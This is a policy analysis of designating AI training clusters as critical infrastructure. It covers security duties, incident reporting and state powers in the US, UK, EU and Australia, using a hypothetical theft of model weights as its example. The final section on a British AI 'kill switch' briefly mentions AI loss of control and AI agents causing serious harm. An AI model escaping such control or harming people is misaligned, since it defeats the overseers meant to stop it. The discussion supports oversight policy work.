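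The House version of the annual defence bill includes a ten-year renewal of the 2015 information-sharing law, but the Senate version does not, according to a November report (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The main obstacle is Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He wants any long renewal to include limits on government pressure over online speech. The dispute has little to do with the law's content, which has support in both parties.

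Renewing the law would still leave a gap for AI. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires. He would still like them to mention distillation attacks, which copy a model by querying it. The tenant's lawyers would presumably also prefer a definition that clearly covers these attacks.

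### Did companies share less?

Companies seem to have become more cautious, but the evidence is thin. Two weeks after the 2015 law lapsed, Axios' *Cyber threat information-sharing slows as lawyers get involved* (2025) reported that sharing had slowed because companies were consulting lawyers about individual pieces of intelligence, which they had not usually done before. Some security firms, including CrowdStrike, promised to keep sharing as usual.

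A year later, Daniel had not seen "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting, or existing ones from doing more. That matters for AI developers because most are new to these arrangements. They would be deciding whether to start sharing under a law that might soon expire, without the contacts, contracts and habits that a bank can fall back on after a decade of exchanging threat data.

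After CIPAC ended, the oil and natural gas sector stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings until DHS restored legal protections, according to FDD. This is the clearest case of a sector that stopped sharing information. Representatives of several industries also said their sectors no longer discussed some sensitive subjects with officials.

None of these accounts includes a count of what companies shared before and after the 2015 law lapsed, and many come from trade groups that were lobbying to restore its protections. The law also lapsed just as a government shutdown began, in a year when CISA was losing staff, so it would be hard to separate the effects even with good data. The safest conclusion is that legal uncertainty slows sharing and can stop some of the most candid exchanges, while established partners mostly keep sharing.

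### The American label creates few duties

A US sector designation would subject companies to incident reporting under CIRCIA and assign a lead agency, which could publish goals and ask companies to meet them. Binding security rules, such as requiring the tenant to encrypt checkpoints or the operator to lock doors, would need another law.

Under the Federal Power Act, grid companies must follow cybersecurity standards, and regulators can fine them more than $1 million a day for a violation. High-risk chemical plants also had to meet federal security standards and screen people with access for links to terrorism, until Congress let the programme expire in July 2023. Those duties lapsed even though chemicals remained one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. If a president created an AI sector by memorandum, training clusters would be in much the same position, designated as critical infrastructure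 but without comparable security duties.

### Duties in Britain, the EU and Australia

Other governments have written duties into law, although most of them fall on the operator and not on the tenant that holds the weights.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill sets only a general standard of "appropriate and proportionate" security, which includes limiting the effects of incidents on the service. Regulators judge other essential services against outcomes, such as whether a company can detect an intruder, and Ofcom would probably do the same for data centres. The operator of the example cluster will not know how much more it must do than a small hosting company until Ofcom publishes guidance.

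The EU's NIS2 is more specific and lists ten minimum measures, including plans for handling incidents, backups, supply-chain security, encryption, access control and, where appropriate, multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. A 2024 EU regulation adds technical detail for data centre providers on the perimeter, power supply and background checks for people whose role requires them.

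NIS2 also makes managers responsible for security. A company's management must approve the security measures, oversee them and take training, and countries must make it possible to hold managers liable for breaches of the rules. If one of the most important companies persistently fails to fix problems, its chief executive can be temporarily banned from holding a management role. The British bill, as introduced in November 2025, relies instead on penalties against the company.

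The Critical Entities Resilience directive looks better suited to physical threats. It requires fences, access controls, recovery plans and management of staff security risks, and it lets companies request background checks, including criminal records, on people in sensitive roles. But data centres are exempt, so a member state that wanted these duties for a training cluster would have to add them in its own law.

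Australia requires the widest range of precautions. The operator of a covered asset must keep a written risk management programme that deals with cyber threats, staff, suppliers, and physical and natural hazards. It must identify its critical workers and assess whether they are suitable, and may use a government background check to do so. Its board must approve an annual report to the authorities. However, if the home affairs minister privately declared the example cluster critical, these duties would apply only if the minister specified this in the declaration.

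The Australian programme is broad but not very demanding on cybersecurity. Operators can choose from several recognised frameworks, including the lowest full level of Australia's Essential Eight, which is meant for attackers using widely available tools rather than for a foreign intelligence service.

| Regime | Main duty | Staff checks | Maximum fine for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK bill, as introduced | Appropriate and proportionate security | Not specified | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, if higher |
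| EU NIS2 | Ten minimum measures, plus technical rules | Where the role requires them | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, if higher, for the most important companies |
| EU Critical Entities directive | Physical protection and recovery, but not for data centres | Company can request them | Set by each country |
| Australian act | Written programme covering four kinds of hazard | Suitability of critical workers | Under A$2 million for each breach |

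Fines set as a percentage matter most at this scale. Suppose the operator's only income is rent from the example cluster, and that the rent just covers the capital cost of about $2.75 billion a year. The British maximum would be about $110 million, or roughly two weeks' rent, and the European maximum about $55 million, or roughly one week's. A cloud company with many other businesses would face a much larger maximum. The Australian fine would be less than six hours' rent, so the board's annual signature is probably the stronger incentive there.

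### Security as a condition of federal land

A government can also impose security duties when it leases out land. In January 2025, President Biden ordered the defence and energy departments to look for federal sites to lease for frontier AI data centres. The White House's *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) asked bidders for a security plan, including rules on who and what could enter the site, and made security one of the criteria for choosing winners.

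The leases were then to require technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, explicitly covering model weights, including those developed or stored "in the course of work performed on the site". That wording could plausibly cover a backup copy of the weights stored off-site. Within a year, the Secretary of Defense was to issue regulations protecting the computing hardware, with penalties and an annual review, and the Secretary of Energy was to impose much the same rules on that department's sites.

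Other conditions went beyond security and would tie a company that accepted the land much more closely to the state than the security rules alone would. The company would have to report its investors, keep out people whom the departments considered a national security risk, and sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a government body, to help evaluate its models. It would also have to make models available for national security work.

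Most of this never took effect. In July 2025 President Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14318, whose size threshold the American Security Project wants to use. The new order still offers federal land for data centres, including on military bases, but focuses on speeding up permits. It mentions security on military sites but sets no standard for protecting model weights. Agencies can still negotiate protections in each lease, though the order does not require them to.

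The approach is still attractive because it needs no new regulatory law from Congress. A lease can bind the operator and require it to bind its tenant, which avoids the problem of placing a duty on the wrong company. A landlord also has a lot of leverage over a company that has put $11 billion of equipment on its land. But a developer that dislikes the terms can build on private land, as the companies in the example have done. If private sites are quicker to build on or cheaper to secure, the developers least willing to spend on security will be the most likely to choose them.

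### Tougher penalties for trespass

Designation can also affect people outside the industry. After the protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline in 2016 and 2017, more than fifteen American states raised the penalties for trespassing on or damaging critical infrastructure.

Oklahoma's 2017 law was an early model. Entering a listed facility without permission carries a fine of at least $1,000, up to six months in jail, or both. If the person intended to damage equipment or impede operations, the offence becomes a felony, with a fine of at least $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Someone who causes damage can be imprisoned for ten years. An organisation that conspires with the offender can be fined ten times as much. The phrase "impede operations" is broad and could cover a protester who enters the site and sits in front of a delivery lorry.

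Whether such a law protects a data centre depends on the state's list. Legislators wrote most of the early lists with energy in mind, naming refineries, pipelines, power stations, water plants and telephone exchanges. Oklahoma's 2017 list did not name data centres. Such a law might therefore cover a power plant or substation on the example cluster's site but not the server halls. A state legislature can add data centres at any time, so a drafter has to check the current text.

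A federal memorandum would not normally change these lists, but it could have an indirect effect. A state definition might refer to federal law, or a legislator could cite the federal label as a reason to add data centres. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because CISA's pandemic list of critical workers was only advisory until states copied it.

### Would designation increase surveillance of critics?

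In *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, an article in the progressive magazine The American Prospect, Boguslaw (2026) argues that AI industry groups want critical infrastructure designation so that companies and federal law enforcement can exchange more information about US citizens. Unnamed sources in the article say the main effect would be more surveillance of individual critics. Boguslaw acknowledges that recent software outages in aviation and banking might seem to support stronger protection for AI data centres, but considers that support superficial. That seems right, since the outages reportedly came from hasty security patches, and guarding a training cluster would not have prevented them.

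The claim about motive is weaker. Boguslaw cites ARI's August report as part of the campaign, but ARI has generally pushed for more regulation of AI companies. Its proposal would also subject those companies to incident reporting and closer federal attention, which a group that only wanted to watch protesters would have little reason to seek.

The 2015 information-sharing law is also poorly suited to watching protesters. It protects the sharing of defensive measures and technical signs of an attack, such as malicious code. A list of people who spoke against a data centre at a planning meeting would not qualify for this protection. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The government can use what it receives for some purposes beyond cybersecurity, including preventing serious violence, but the information must still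 describe a cyber threat.

The objection is much stronger for physical security. ANCHOR-CI brings law enforcement and intelligence officials together with infrastructure companies in meetings closed to the public, and it covers more than cyberattacks. Companies and police can treat a protest movement as a security threat, and closed meetings would make that harder for outsiders to notice. In 2017 The Intercept published leaked documents from TigerSwan, a security firm working for the company behind the Dakota Access Pipeline. The documents compared the movement against the pipeline to a jihadist insurgency and showed close cooperation with police. This case does not prove that designation causes surveillance, because the pipeline company might well have hired TigerSwan whatever the legal status of pipelines.

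Supporters of closer cooperation can point to a bombing and a foiled plot. On Christmas Day 2020 a man blew up a motorhome outside an AT&T building in Nashville, disrupting emergency calls in several states. In April 2021 the FBI arrested Seth Pendley, a Texan who planned to destroy an Amazon data centre in Virginia with explosives. A member of the public had reported his posts on a militia forum, and an undercover FBI employee supplied him with fake bombs. Pendley was sentenced to ten years in prison.

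Both cases show that the danger is real, but neither gives much reason for a new designation. The FBI stopped Pendley with a tip and ordinary criminal law, before any AI sector existed. Communications was already a critical infrastructure sector when the Nashville bomb went off. Police had been warned more than a year earlier that the man was building explosives in the vehicle. Officers knocked on his door and got no answer, and better handling of that warning would have helped more than another council.

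A designation could still help a site's guards by giving them a named contact at the FBI and a free inspection of the perimeter. Neither requires keeping files on people who oppose data centres. The government could limit what participants share about individuals to credible evidence of violence, damage or unauthorised entry, and forbid them to collect information on lawful protest. It could also have an outside inspector check what they exchange, since the public cannot attend the meetings. State legislators who add data centres to their trespass laws could reserve felony penalties for people who damage equipment or intend to, and leave protesters who only block a lorry to be dealt with under ordinary law.

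## Reporting attacks and thefts to the state

Incident reporting is the main duty that an American sector designation would bring. A reporting law has to define which attacks must be reported, by which company, how soon and to whom, and what officials may do with the information. The example cluster is hard to cover because a thief can copy the weights without interrupting anything, and the company that loses them does not run the building.

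### What CIRCIA would require

Congress passed CIRCIA in March 2022 but left most of the definitions to CISA. The only public version of the rule is the proposal, CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024). Under the proposal, a company is a "covered entity" if it belongs to one of the 16 sectors and either exceeds the federal size limit for a small business or meets a criterion for its sector, such as owning a hospital with at least 100 beds.

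A covered entity must report a "substantial cyber incident", which is one that leads to any of these effects:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of its information system or network
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operational systems and processes
- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods or services
- unauthorised access to its systems or non-public information through a compromised cloud provider, other data host or supply chain

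Copying the example cluster's weights would almost certainly count as a substantial loss of confidentiality, because CISA says a large data breach or other meaningful exfiltration of data typically would. Access through a compromised supplier would be reportable regardless of severity. If an intruder reached the tenant's files through the operator's hacked software, the tenant would have to report it even if the intruder only looked at them.

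An incident counts only if the harm actually happened. A blocked phishing email does not count, and neither does a lost password that the company disabled before anyone used it. Distillation attacks are harder to classify. A rival that opens ordinary customer accounts and trains an imitation on the model's answers has broken the developer's terms, but it has arguably not compromised an information system, which the definition requires.

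The company must report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, even if it does not yet know the cause. It must report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it, even if the attack was otherwise too minor to report. The 24-hour deadline would probably also apply if the tenant paid a thief not to publish its weights, because the proposed definition of ransomware includes compromising the confidentiality of data to extort money.

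The company submits the report to CISA through a web form. The report describes the affected systems and where they are, the flaws the attacker exploited, the defences in place, the kind of information the attacker took and whatever the company knows about the attacker. The company must send updates until it tells CISA that the incident is over. It must also keep its logs, forensic copies of affected machines and records of outgoing data volumes for at least two years after its last required report. But it does not have to create records it does not have, so a tenant that never logged outgoing traffic could comply and still be unable to tell CISA what it lost.

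### Would CIRCIA reach AI companies without a new sector?

ARI expects a new AI sector to bring its members under CIRCIA. The proposed rule would probably cover most of the large ones anyway.

The operator of the example cluster is a data hosting company, which puts it in the IT sector. A hosting company counts as a small business if its receipts are no more than about $40 million a year, and the operator receives almost 70 times that in rent ($2.75 billion). Most developers that can afford such rent also have far too much revenue to count as small.

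Smaller IT companies are covered if they knowingly supply IT products or services to the federal government, or if they sell or maintain software with certain powerful features, such as privileged access to computing resources. A coding agent that runs commands on a customer's machine arguably has such access.

The developer most likely to escape the reporting duty is a well-funded laboratory with no product. It could spend billions of investors' dollars on training while its receipts stayed below the size limit. With nothing to sell, it would also meet neither of the IT criteria, even though its weights could be worth stealing. Designating AI as a new sector might not close this gap, because the size limit would still apply unless CISA also wrote a criterion for AI developers.

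A new sector would remove any doubt about whether an AI developer belongs to the IT sector. That is a modest gain, and CISA could achieve the same thing by adding a sentence to the final rule.

An operator covered by the reporting rules does not become responsible for reporting its tenant's losses. CISA explains that a cloud company or other service provider must report only if it is a covered entity and suffers a substantial impact itself. That impact could include harm to customers so widespread that it disrupts the provider's own business, but the theft of one copy of one customer's model would not cause such disruption.

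### What officials could do with a report

Under the proposed rule, CISA could share a report across the federal government, but agencies could use it only for listed purposes. These include cybersecurity, responding to specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, and prosecuting certain crimes, including espionage and theft of trade secrets. The FBI could therefore use the tenant's report to pursue the thief.

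Regulators could not use information obtained solely from a report to take action against the company, unless they let companies file with CISA instead of filing with the regulator. They could use the information to develop cybersecurity rules. The report would be exempt from freedom of information laws, and nobody could use it as evidence in court or sue the company for filing it.

This protection does not cover the incident itself, as Frank Balonis of the security firm Kiteworks points out in Poireault (2026), *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*. An investor who sued the tenant over a theft could not obtain the CISA report but could still demand the server logs.

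If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report, it can request information and, at least 72 hours later, issue a subpoena. Only CISA's director can authorise one. The company has seven days to appeal, and a court can punish refusal to comply as contempt. Information that CISA obtains by subpoena lacks the protections that apply to ordinary reports, and the director can pass it to prosecutors or regulators.

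A company therefore gets much better terms by reporting on time than by waiting for a subpoena. The proposal sets no fine for failing to report, but CISA can refer a company to the officials who bar firms from federal contracts. That threat is serious mainly for developers with government customers. The government would need authority under another law to give the company orders after a report.

### Where the rule stands

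CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule, then missed later targets of May and September 2026. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, according to the government's list of pending rules, *Executive Order Review Search Results*. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still there on 10 November. At that point only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

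The final text may differ from the proposal. According to a law firm's note, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (Wiley, 2026), the draft final rule is not public, and companies might still raise issues including its scope, triggers and deadlines. *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (Federal News Network, 2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements. That could mean fewer duplicate reports, but it does not show whether the definitions have changed.

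Until the rule takes effect, the tenant can report voluntarily. CISA expanded its reporting form in November, and it now includes a question about whether an insider was involved. The tenant can ask for the same protection against disclosure that applies to other information about critical infrastructure that is shared voluntarily.

Government contracts can create separate reporting duties. Defence contractors already have to report some incidents to the Pentagon. Planned rules on sensitive but unclassified government information will require other federal contractors to report breaches within 72 hours, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line* (Starks, 2026). Because these rules cover the government's information, they would probably not apply to the theft of a commercial model from a cluster that held no government data.

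### Britain, the EU and Australia

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require an initial notification within 24 hours and a full report within 72 (Shelby, 2026, *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*). Both would go to Ofcom and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) at the same time. Data centre operators would also have to alert affected customers.

The British bill covers incidents that are capable of having a significant impact, even if they have not had one yet. Shelby gives the example of an attacker who establishes covert access for later use. CIRCIA requires actual harm, but CISA would typically treat an intruder's persistent access alone as a substantial loss of confidentiality, so the difference is smaller than it sounds.

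In September the British government widened the range of data that providers must consider when deciding whether an incident is reportable, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). This may make more incidents reportable, but an operator can assess only the incidents it knows about.

Under NIS2, the national authority or its incident response team must receive an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. The EU's 2024 regulation for digital companies defines more precisely which incidents must be reported. A data centre provider must report, for example, if its service is completely unavailable, if someone compromises physical access to the building, or if an attack exposes the provider's own trade secrets. A tenant's weights are the tenant's trade secret, so the provider would not normally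 have to report their theft under the last of these tests.

In Australia, the responsible company must report an incident within 12 hours if it significantly affects the availability of a critical asset, and within 72 hours if it has another relevant impact. Reports go to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. A relevant impact can be a loss of confidentiality, including of information stored in the asset, so the Australian law comes closer than the other two to covering stolen weights. But the 12-hour deadline is only for incidents that affect availability. As with the Australian security duties, the reporting duty would apply to the example cluster only if a private declaration included it.

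### State AI laws

Three American states have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents, whether or not AI is designated as critical infrastructure. These laws put the duty on the company that trains the model, which avoids the problem of regulating only the data centre.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The example cluster could reach that figure in about two weeks at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed. A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

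The definition mentions stolen weights but covers a theft only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The tenant could know that a foreign intelligence service had its model and still have no duty to report the theft to California. If someone used the model to hurt people a year later, the duty would arise then, if the tenant learned of the connection. The condition makes sense in a law about physical harm from AI, but it means the state may not get the early warning that would be most useful after a theft.

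New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered theft of weights if the theft provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which was a much better trigger for reporting. Later amendments brought the law close to California's and apparently added the same requirement of death or injury.

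Illinois's SB 315 takes a similar approach and also applies from the start of 2027. Whether it covers a theft that has not yet hurt anyone depends on whether its definition has the same condition. From 2028 it also requires annual independent audits, which might find weaknesses before a thief exploits them.

### A theft, hour by hour

Suppose a thief steals a researcher's password and uses it to copy the latest checkpoint from the example cluster. At hour 0, one of the tenant's security engineers notices that the account sent an unusual amount of data to an unknown server overnight. At hour 4, the researcher says she was asleep at the time. At hour 10, the logs show that about a terabyte left the cluster, and the tenant reasonably believes that someone has copied its weights.

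The operator has noticed nothing because power and cooling are normal, every chip is running, and the transfer looked like the encrypted traffic the tenant sends every day.

The table shows what each law would require if the cluster were in its territory and the tenant had no relevant government contract. It includes the proposed American rule and the British bill as if they were in force.

| Law | Operator | Tenant |
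|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA, as proposed | No duty | Report to CISA by hour 82 |
| California SB 53 | No duty | No duty unless the theft leads to death or injury |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No duty | Apparently the same condition as California |
| UK bill | No duty while its own service is unaffected | No duty as a tenant |
| EU NIS2 | No duty while its own service is unaffected | No duty as a tenant |
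| Australian act, if the minister declares the site and includes reporting | 72 hours from learning of the theft | No duty unless the declaration makes it responsible |

CIRCIA's 72 hours start at hour 10, when the tenant has good reason to believe the theft happened, not when the engineer first became suspicious, so the deadline falls at hour 82. If selling access to its models made the tenant a cloud provider in the EU, it would have to report the theft of its own trade secrets, with an early warning due by hour 34 and a notification by hour 82.

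In Australia, the operator's reporting deadline may never start to run, because the tenant has no duty to tell the operator about the theft. In the United States, the CIRCIA rule is not yet in effect, so none of these laws would require the operator or the tenant to report the theft to the government.

The result changes if the thief gets in through the operator's systems, for example by hacking the software it uses to manage servers remotely. The operator would then probably have to report in Britain and the EU, and the British bill would also require it to warn the tenant. Under the proposed CIRCIA rule, the tenant would have to report the unauthorised access. The operator might also have to report the damage to its network, in which case both companies would be reporting the same theft.

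### Are the reports worth the cost?

The best argument for reporting is that it can warn other targets. CISA notes that the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers hid malware in a software company's legitimate updates, was a major reason for passing CIRCIA. AI developers also share suppliers, so if the thief entered through a flaw in widely used server management software, the tenant's report could help several other developers find the same intruder, although three days is slow for such a warning.

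Reports would also help officials count thefts. No theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, but that is weak evidence that none had happened, because victims had little obligation to disclose one. There are so few frontier developers that the count would be too small for useful statistics, and it would miss undetected thefts. But knowing whether the number was zero or three would still help a government decide how much security to require.

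Duplicate reporting is a burden. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) cites a federal count of 22 agencies with reporting requirements, using 13 forms and 10 websites. Only three agencies accepted another agency's form. Even within the Department of Homeland Security, three agencies have overlapping jurisdiction over transport and critical infrastructure and have moved to impose their own requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity: Considerations on Regulatory Harmonization*.

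CIRCIA would let a company file with another federal agency instead of CISA if that agency had an agreement with CISA and asked for similar information on a similar schedule. A report to a state would not qualify. If a theft led to injuries, the tenant might have to file separately with CISA and several states while still trying to remove the intruder.

The financial cost of reporting is small for companies of this size. CISA expected its rule to cost the public and private sectors more than $2.6 billion by 2033 and to produce over 200,000 reports, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2024). That is roughly $13,000 per report, or about what it costs to own the example cluster for two and a half minutes, and it includes the costs of companies that read the rule but never file a report.

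More seriously, the reports are themselves worth stealing. The tenant's report would describe where its systems are, which defences it had and how the thief got past them. If the tenant had not yet fixed the flaw, a second attacker could use the report as instructions.

In January 2024 hackers broke into the online tool that CISA used to collect security plans and vulnerability assessments from high-risk chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken the data, but it warned companies that they might have had access to it. A collection of reports from the few companies that train frontier models would be smaller but probably more attractive to a foreign intelligence service.

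Healey argues that governments should first work out which decisions a report should inform, then set its deadline and questions accordingly. For stolen weights, that suggests splitting the report in two. Officials who want to warn other developers need technical signs of the attack within hours, but not a description of the victim's defences. Officials preparing for misuse of the stolen model need to know which model it was, what it can do and whether the thief can easily remove its safeguards. CISA's proposed form has no questions specifically about any of this.

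The company could send both sets of information promptly but keep the detailed forensic records on its own systems, where investigators could examine them. This would make the government's database less useful to a thief, though investigators would depend on the company to preserve the evidence.

The company that controls access to a model's weights should have to report any unauthorised access to them or unauthorised copying of them to the state, even if no service stopped and no one was hurt. The cluster's operator should have to tell its tenant promptly about any intrusion that might have exposed the weights. A legislature could add these rules to an existing AI law without designating any cluster as critical infrastructure.

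## Powers to inspect, direct and take over a cluster

An incident report tells officials that weights may be leaving a cluster, but it does not let them do anything about it. For that they need powers of access, which run from mild to drastic:

- demand information from the company
- inspect its premises and systems
- install monitoring on its network
- order it to do something or to stop doing something (a direction power)
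- act on its systems themselves (a step-in power)

Critical infrastructure status can bring all five of these powers or none. Australia attaches all five and Britain's pending bill would grant most of them, while the United States attaches almost none and relies on other laws. The effect on the company depends largely on who signs the order, what that person must believe before signing, whether the company may disclose the order, and whether a court can overturn it.

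### Australia has the full set

Australia's powers would apply to the example cluster only if the home affairs minister had privately declared it critical. Suppose the minister has done so and the declaration covers the tenant's systems as well as the operator's building.

| Power | Who authorises it | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Secretary of Home Affairs (the department's top official), with the minister's authorisation in an emergency | The information is relevant to the asset or the incident |
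| Inspect | The company, by consenting, or a magistrate, by warrant | Inspectors need to check compliance |
| Install monitoring software | Secretary | The asset is a system of national significance and its owner cannot supply the reports itself |
| Order action | Minister, then Secretary | The incident threatens serious national harm and the company is unwilling or unable to deal with it |
| Act on the systems | Minister, with the agreement of the Prime Minister and the defence minister | As for an order, and an order would not work |

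The milder powers apply in ordinary times. The Secretary can ask owners and operators for information to assess risks or to help decide whether the minister should issue a direction. In a fact sheet on the original 2018 act, the Department of Home Affairs promises to keep the answers confidential.

Monitoring applies to systems of national significance, a smaller group that the minister selects privately from assets already classed as critical. There were 168 by 2023. The Secretary can require their owners to keep an incident response plan, run exercises, assess their vulnerabilities, and send technical information about their systems to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). If an owner cannot produce that information, the Secretary can make the owner install software that sends it to ASD automatically. On the example cluster, this software could reveal an unusual flow of data at night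 without anyone having to open a checkpoint.

The minister can issue two kinds of order. Under the older kind, set out in section 32 of the act, which the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces, the minister can direct an operator to do or refrain from doing something if there is a risk of an act or omission "prejudicial to security". The minister must first get an adverse assessment from the domestic intelligence agency and try to negotiate in good faith. These steps can take weeks, so the order suits slow threats, such as a foreign-controlled contractor who services the cooling, but would be no use during a theft.

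The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's *Responding to Serious Cyber Security Incidents* (2022) describes three emergency powers in Part 3A of the act. The minister can authorise the Secretary to demand information, order action or ask ASD to intervene. The incident must affect a critical asset or be likely to, and there must be a material risk of serious harm to the country's stability, defence or national security. The powers are available only if no other regulatory system could deal with the incident effectively. The theft of a frontier model by a foreign intelligence service would probably qualify, because a loss of confidentiality counts as an impact under the act.

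The Secretary could order the tenant to disconnect a server or preserve its logs. An order must be necessary, proportionate and technically feasible. A company that disobeys commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Companies are protected from lawsuits over what they do in good faith to comply.

If ASD steps in, its officers can enter the site, analyse computers, install programs, disconnect equipment, and copy, alter or delete data. Police officers can accompany them and use force against property, such as a locked door, but not against people. ASD cannot use these powers to hack the attacker in return. Each authorisation lasts at most 20 days, though the minister can issue another.

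A company has few ways to challenge this. The *Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Act 2021* (2021) exempted Part 3A decisions from review under the main judicial review statute. Under the constitution, the High Court can still decide whether a minister acted lawfully, but a case would be slow and much of the evidence would be secret. The law firm Lander & Rogers notes that the Secretary must also send a written report on the incident to Parliament's intelligence committee, which is a check only after the event. The existence of an authorisation is protected information, so the tenant might not be allowed to tell its investors that intelligence officers had worked on its servers.

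For a frontier cluster, the most important limit is probably the requirement that the company be unwilling or unable to act. If a developer's security team is already cutting the connection, the company is willing and able to act, so ASD could offer help but not impose it. The powers are more useful against a company that refuses to stop a profitable service, or one whose own security staff are suspects.

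ASD is not publicly known to have used its step-in power. The law had an early test in September 2022, when someone stole the personal data of almost 10 million customers of the telephone company Optus. Clare O'Neil, the home affairs minister, later called the law "bloody useless" for such an incident. The phones had kept working, and most of the harm lay in what criminals might do with the data. Stolen model weights would present much the same problem, since the cluster could keep running while the thieves used them elsewhere.

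Parliament amended the act in 2024 to cover more systems that store business-critical data, and to let the government manage the consequences of an incident as well as the incident itself. The amendments also let the government demand information and issue orders over physical hazards, but ASD can still step in only for cyber incidents. If someone damaged the example cluster's transformers, the Secretary could therefore order the operator to act, but ASD could not take over.

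### Britain's national security directions

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give the Secretary of State, a senior minister, the power to issue directions but no step-in power. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) describe the version introduced in November 2025. To issue a direction, the minister must judge that an actual or threatened compromise of a relevant system poses a risk to national security, and that the direction is necessary and proportionate.

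In one of the department's examples, the minister could issue a direction over suspected data exfiltration even if it would not disrupt the essential service. The theft of weights fits this example closely, so the government could order action against a theft that nobody was required to report.

A direction could require a company to increase its monitoring or isolate high-risk systems, according to Cyber Exchange's *Government introduces the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. The department also gives a hypothetical example in which a hostile state hides on a company's network by using only the company's normal tools. The minister could then order the company to confirm the intrusion and remove the intruder.

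The minister must consult the company before giving a direction if that is practicable and would not harm national security. The minister can also withhold the reasons for a direction, forbid the company to disclose the direction's existence, and override other regulatory duties that conflict with it. The company needs the minister's approval for any expert it hires to help it comply. The national security part of the bill, as introduced, has no separate appeal clause, so the company would probably have to challenge a direction through judicial review, perhaps with some evidence heard in secret.

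The powers to demand information and inspect are broad. The minister can make a company create information it would not otherwise have, and can demand information held abroad. Inspectors checking compliance with a direction can enter business premises at any reasonable time. They cannot demand privileged legal communications, and they have no power over equipment or people outside the United Kingdom.

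A company that disobeyed a direction could face a penalty of up to £17 million or 10 per cent of its turnover, whichever is higher. For the example operator, with rent of $2.75 billion a year, the maximum would be about $275 million, two and a half times the maximum for ordinary security failures. Because the direction would go to the operator, it could make the operator disconnect the tenant's servers, but it could not make the tenant change its passwords unless the tenant was regulated for some other reason.

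In August 2026 the government proposed adding a power over suppliers. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reports that ministers could order companies, including data centre operators, to stop buying from a vendor or to disable or remove equipment already installed. Ministers would have to publish a notice naming the company that received the order, but not the vendor, and would have no duty to send the vendor a copy. At the example cluster, such an order could require the operator to remove a network switch that the government believed a foreign service had tampered with, and an order naming the maker of the AI chips could close the site.

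British officials would need the company's consent or a warrant under surveillance law to work directly on its servers. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows the intelligence services to interfere with equipment if a Secretary of State issues a warrant and a judicial commissioner approves it. That power exists whether or not the site is critical infrastructure.

### What became of the British "kill switch"

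In September 2026 British politicians considered a more drastic power, over AI systems rather than the buildings that house them. Howse reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. Three days later, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems.

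The Cabinet Office rejected the proposed shutdown power on 11 September. It said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, 2026). A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026).

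That objection is reasonable for blocking a foreign model but weaker for a training cluster in the UK. An order to isolate the example cluster would physically stop the work there, wherever the tenant's other sites were. If the bill passes, ministers could probably use a national security direction to isolate the cluster when the danger came from a compromised system. It would be harder to use one against a cluster that was working as its owners intended but producing a model that ministers thought dangerous.

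In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a statement on 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that the government was considering how the bill could deal with AI cyber risks and loss of control, for instance through reports of near misses. The government was also planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The narrower idea of restricting access was not among the measures in the statement. The government's AI Security Institute was already testing unreleased models through arrangements with the developers, which shows officials what a model can do without giving them control of a cluster.

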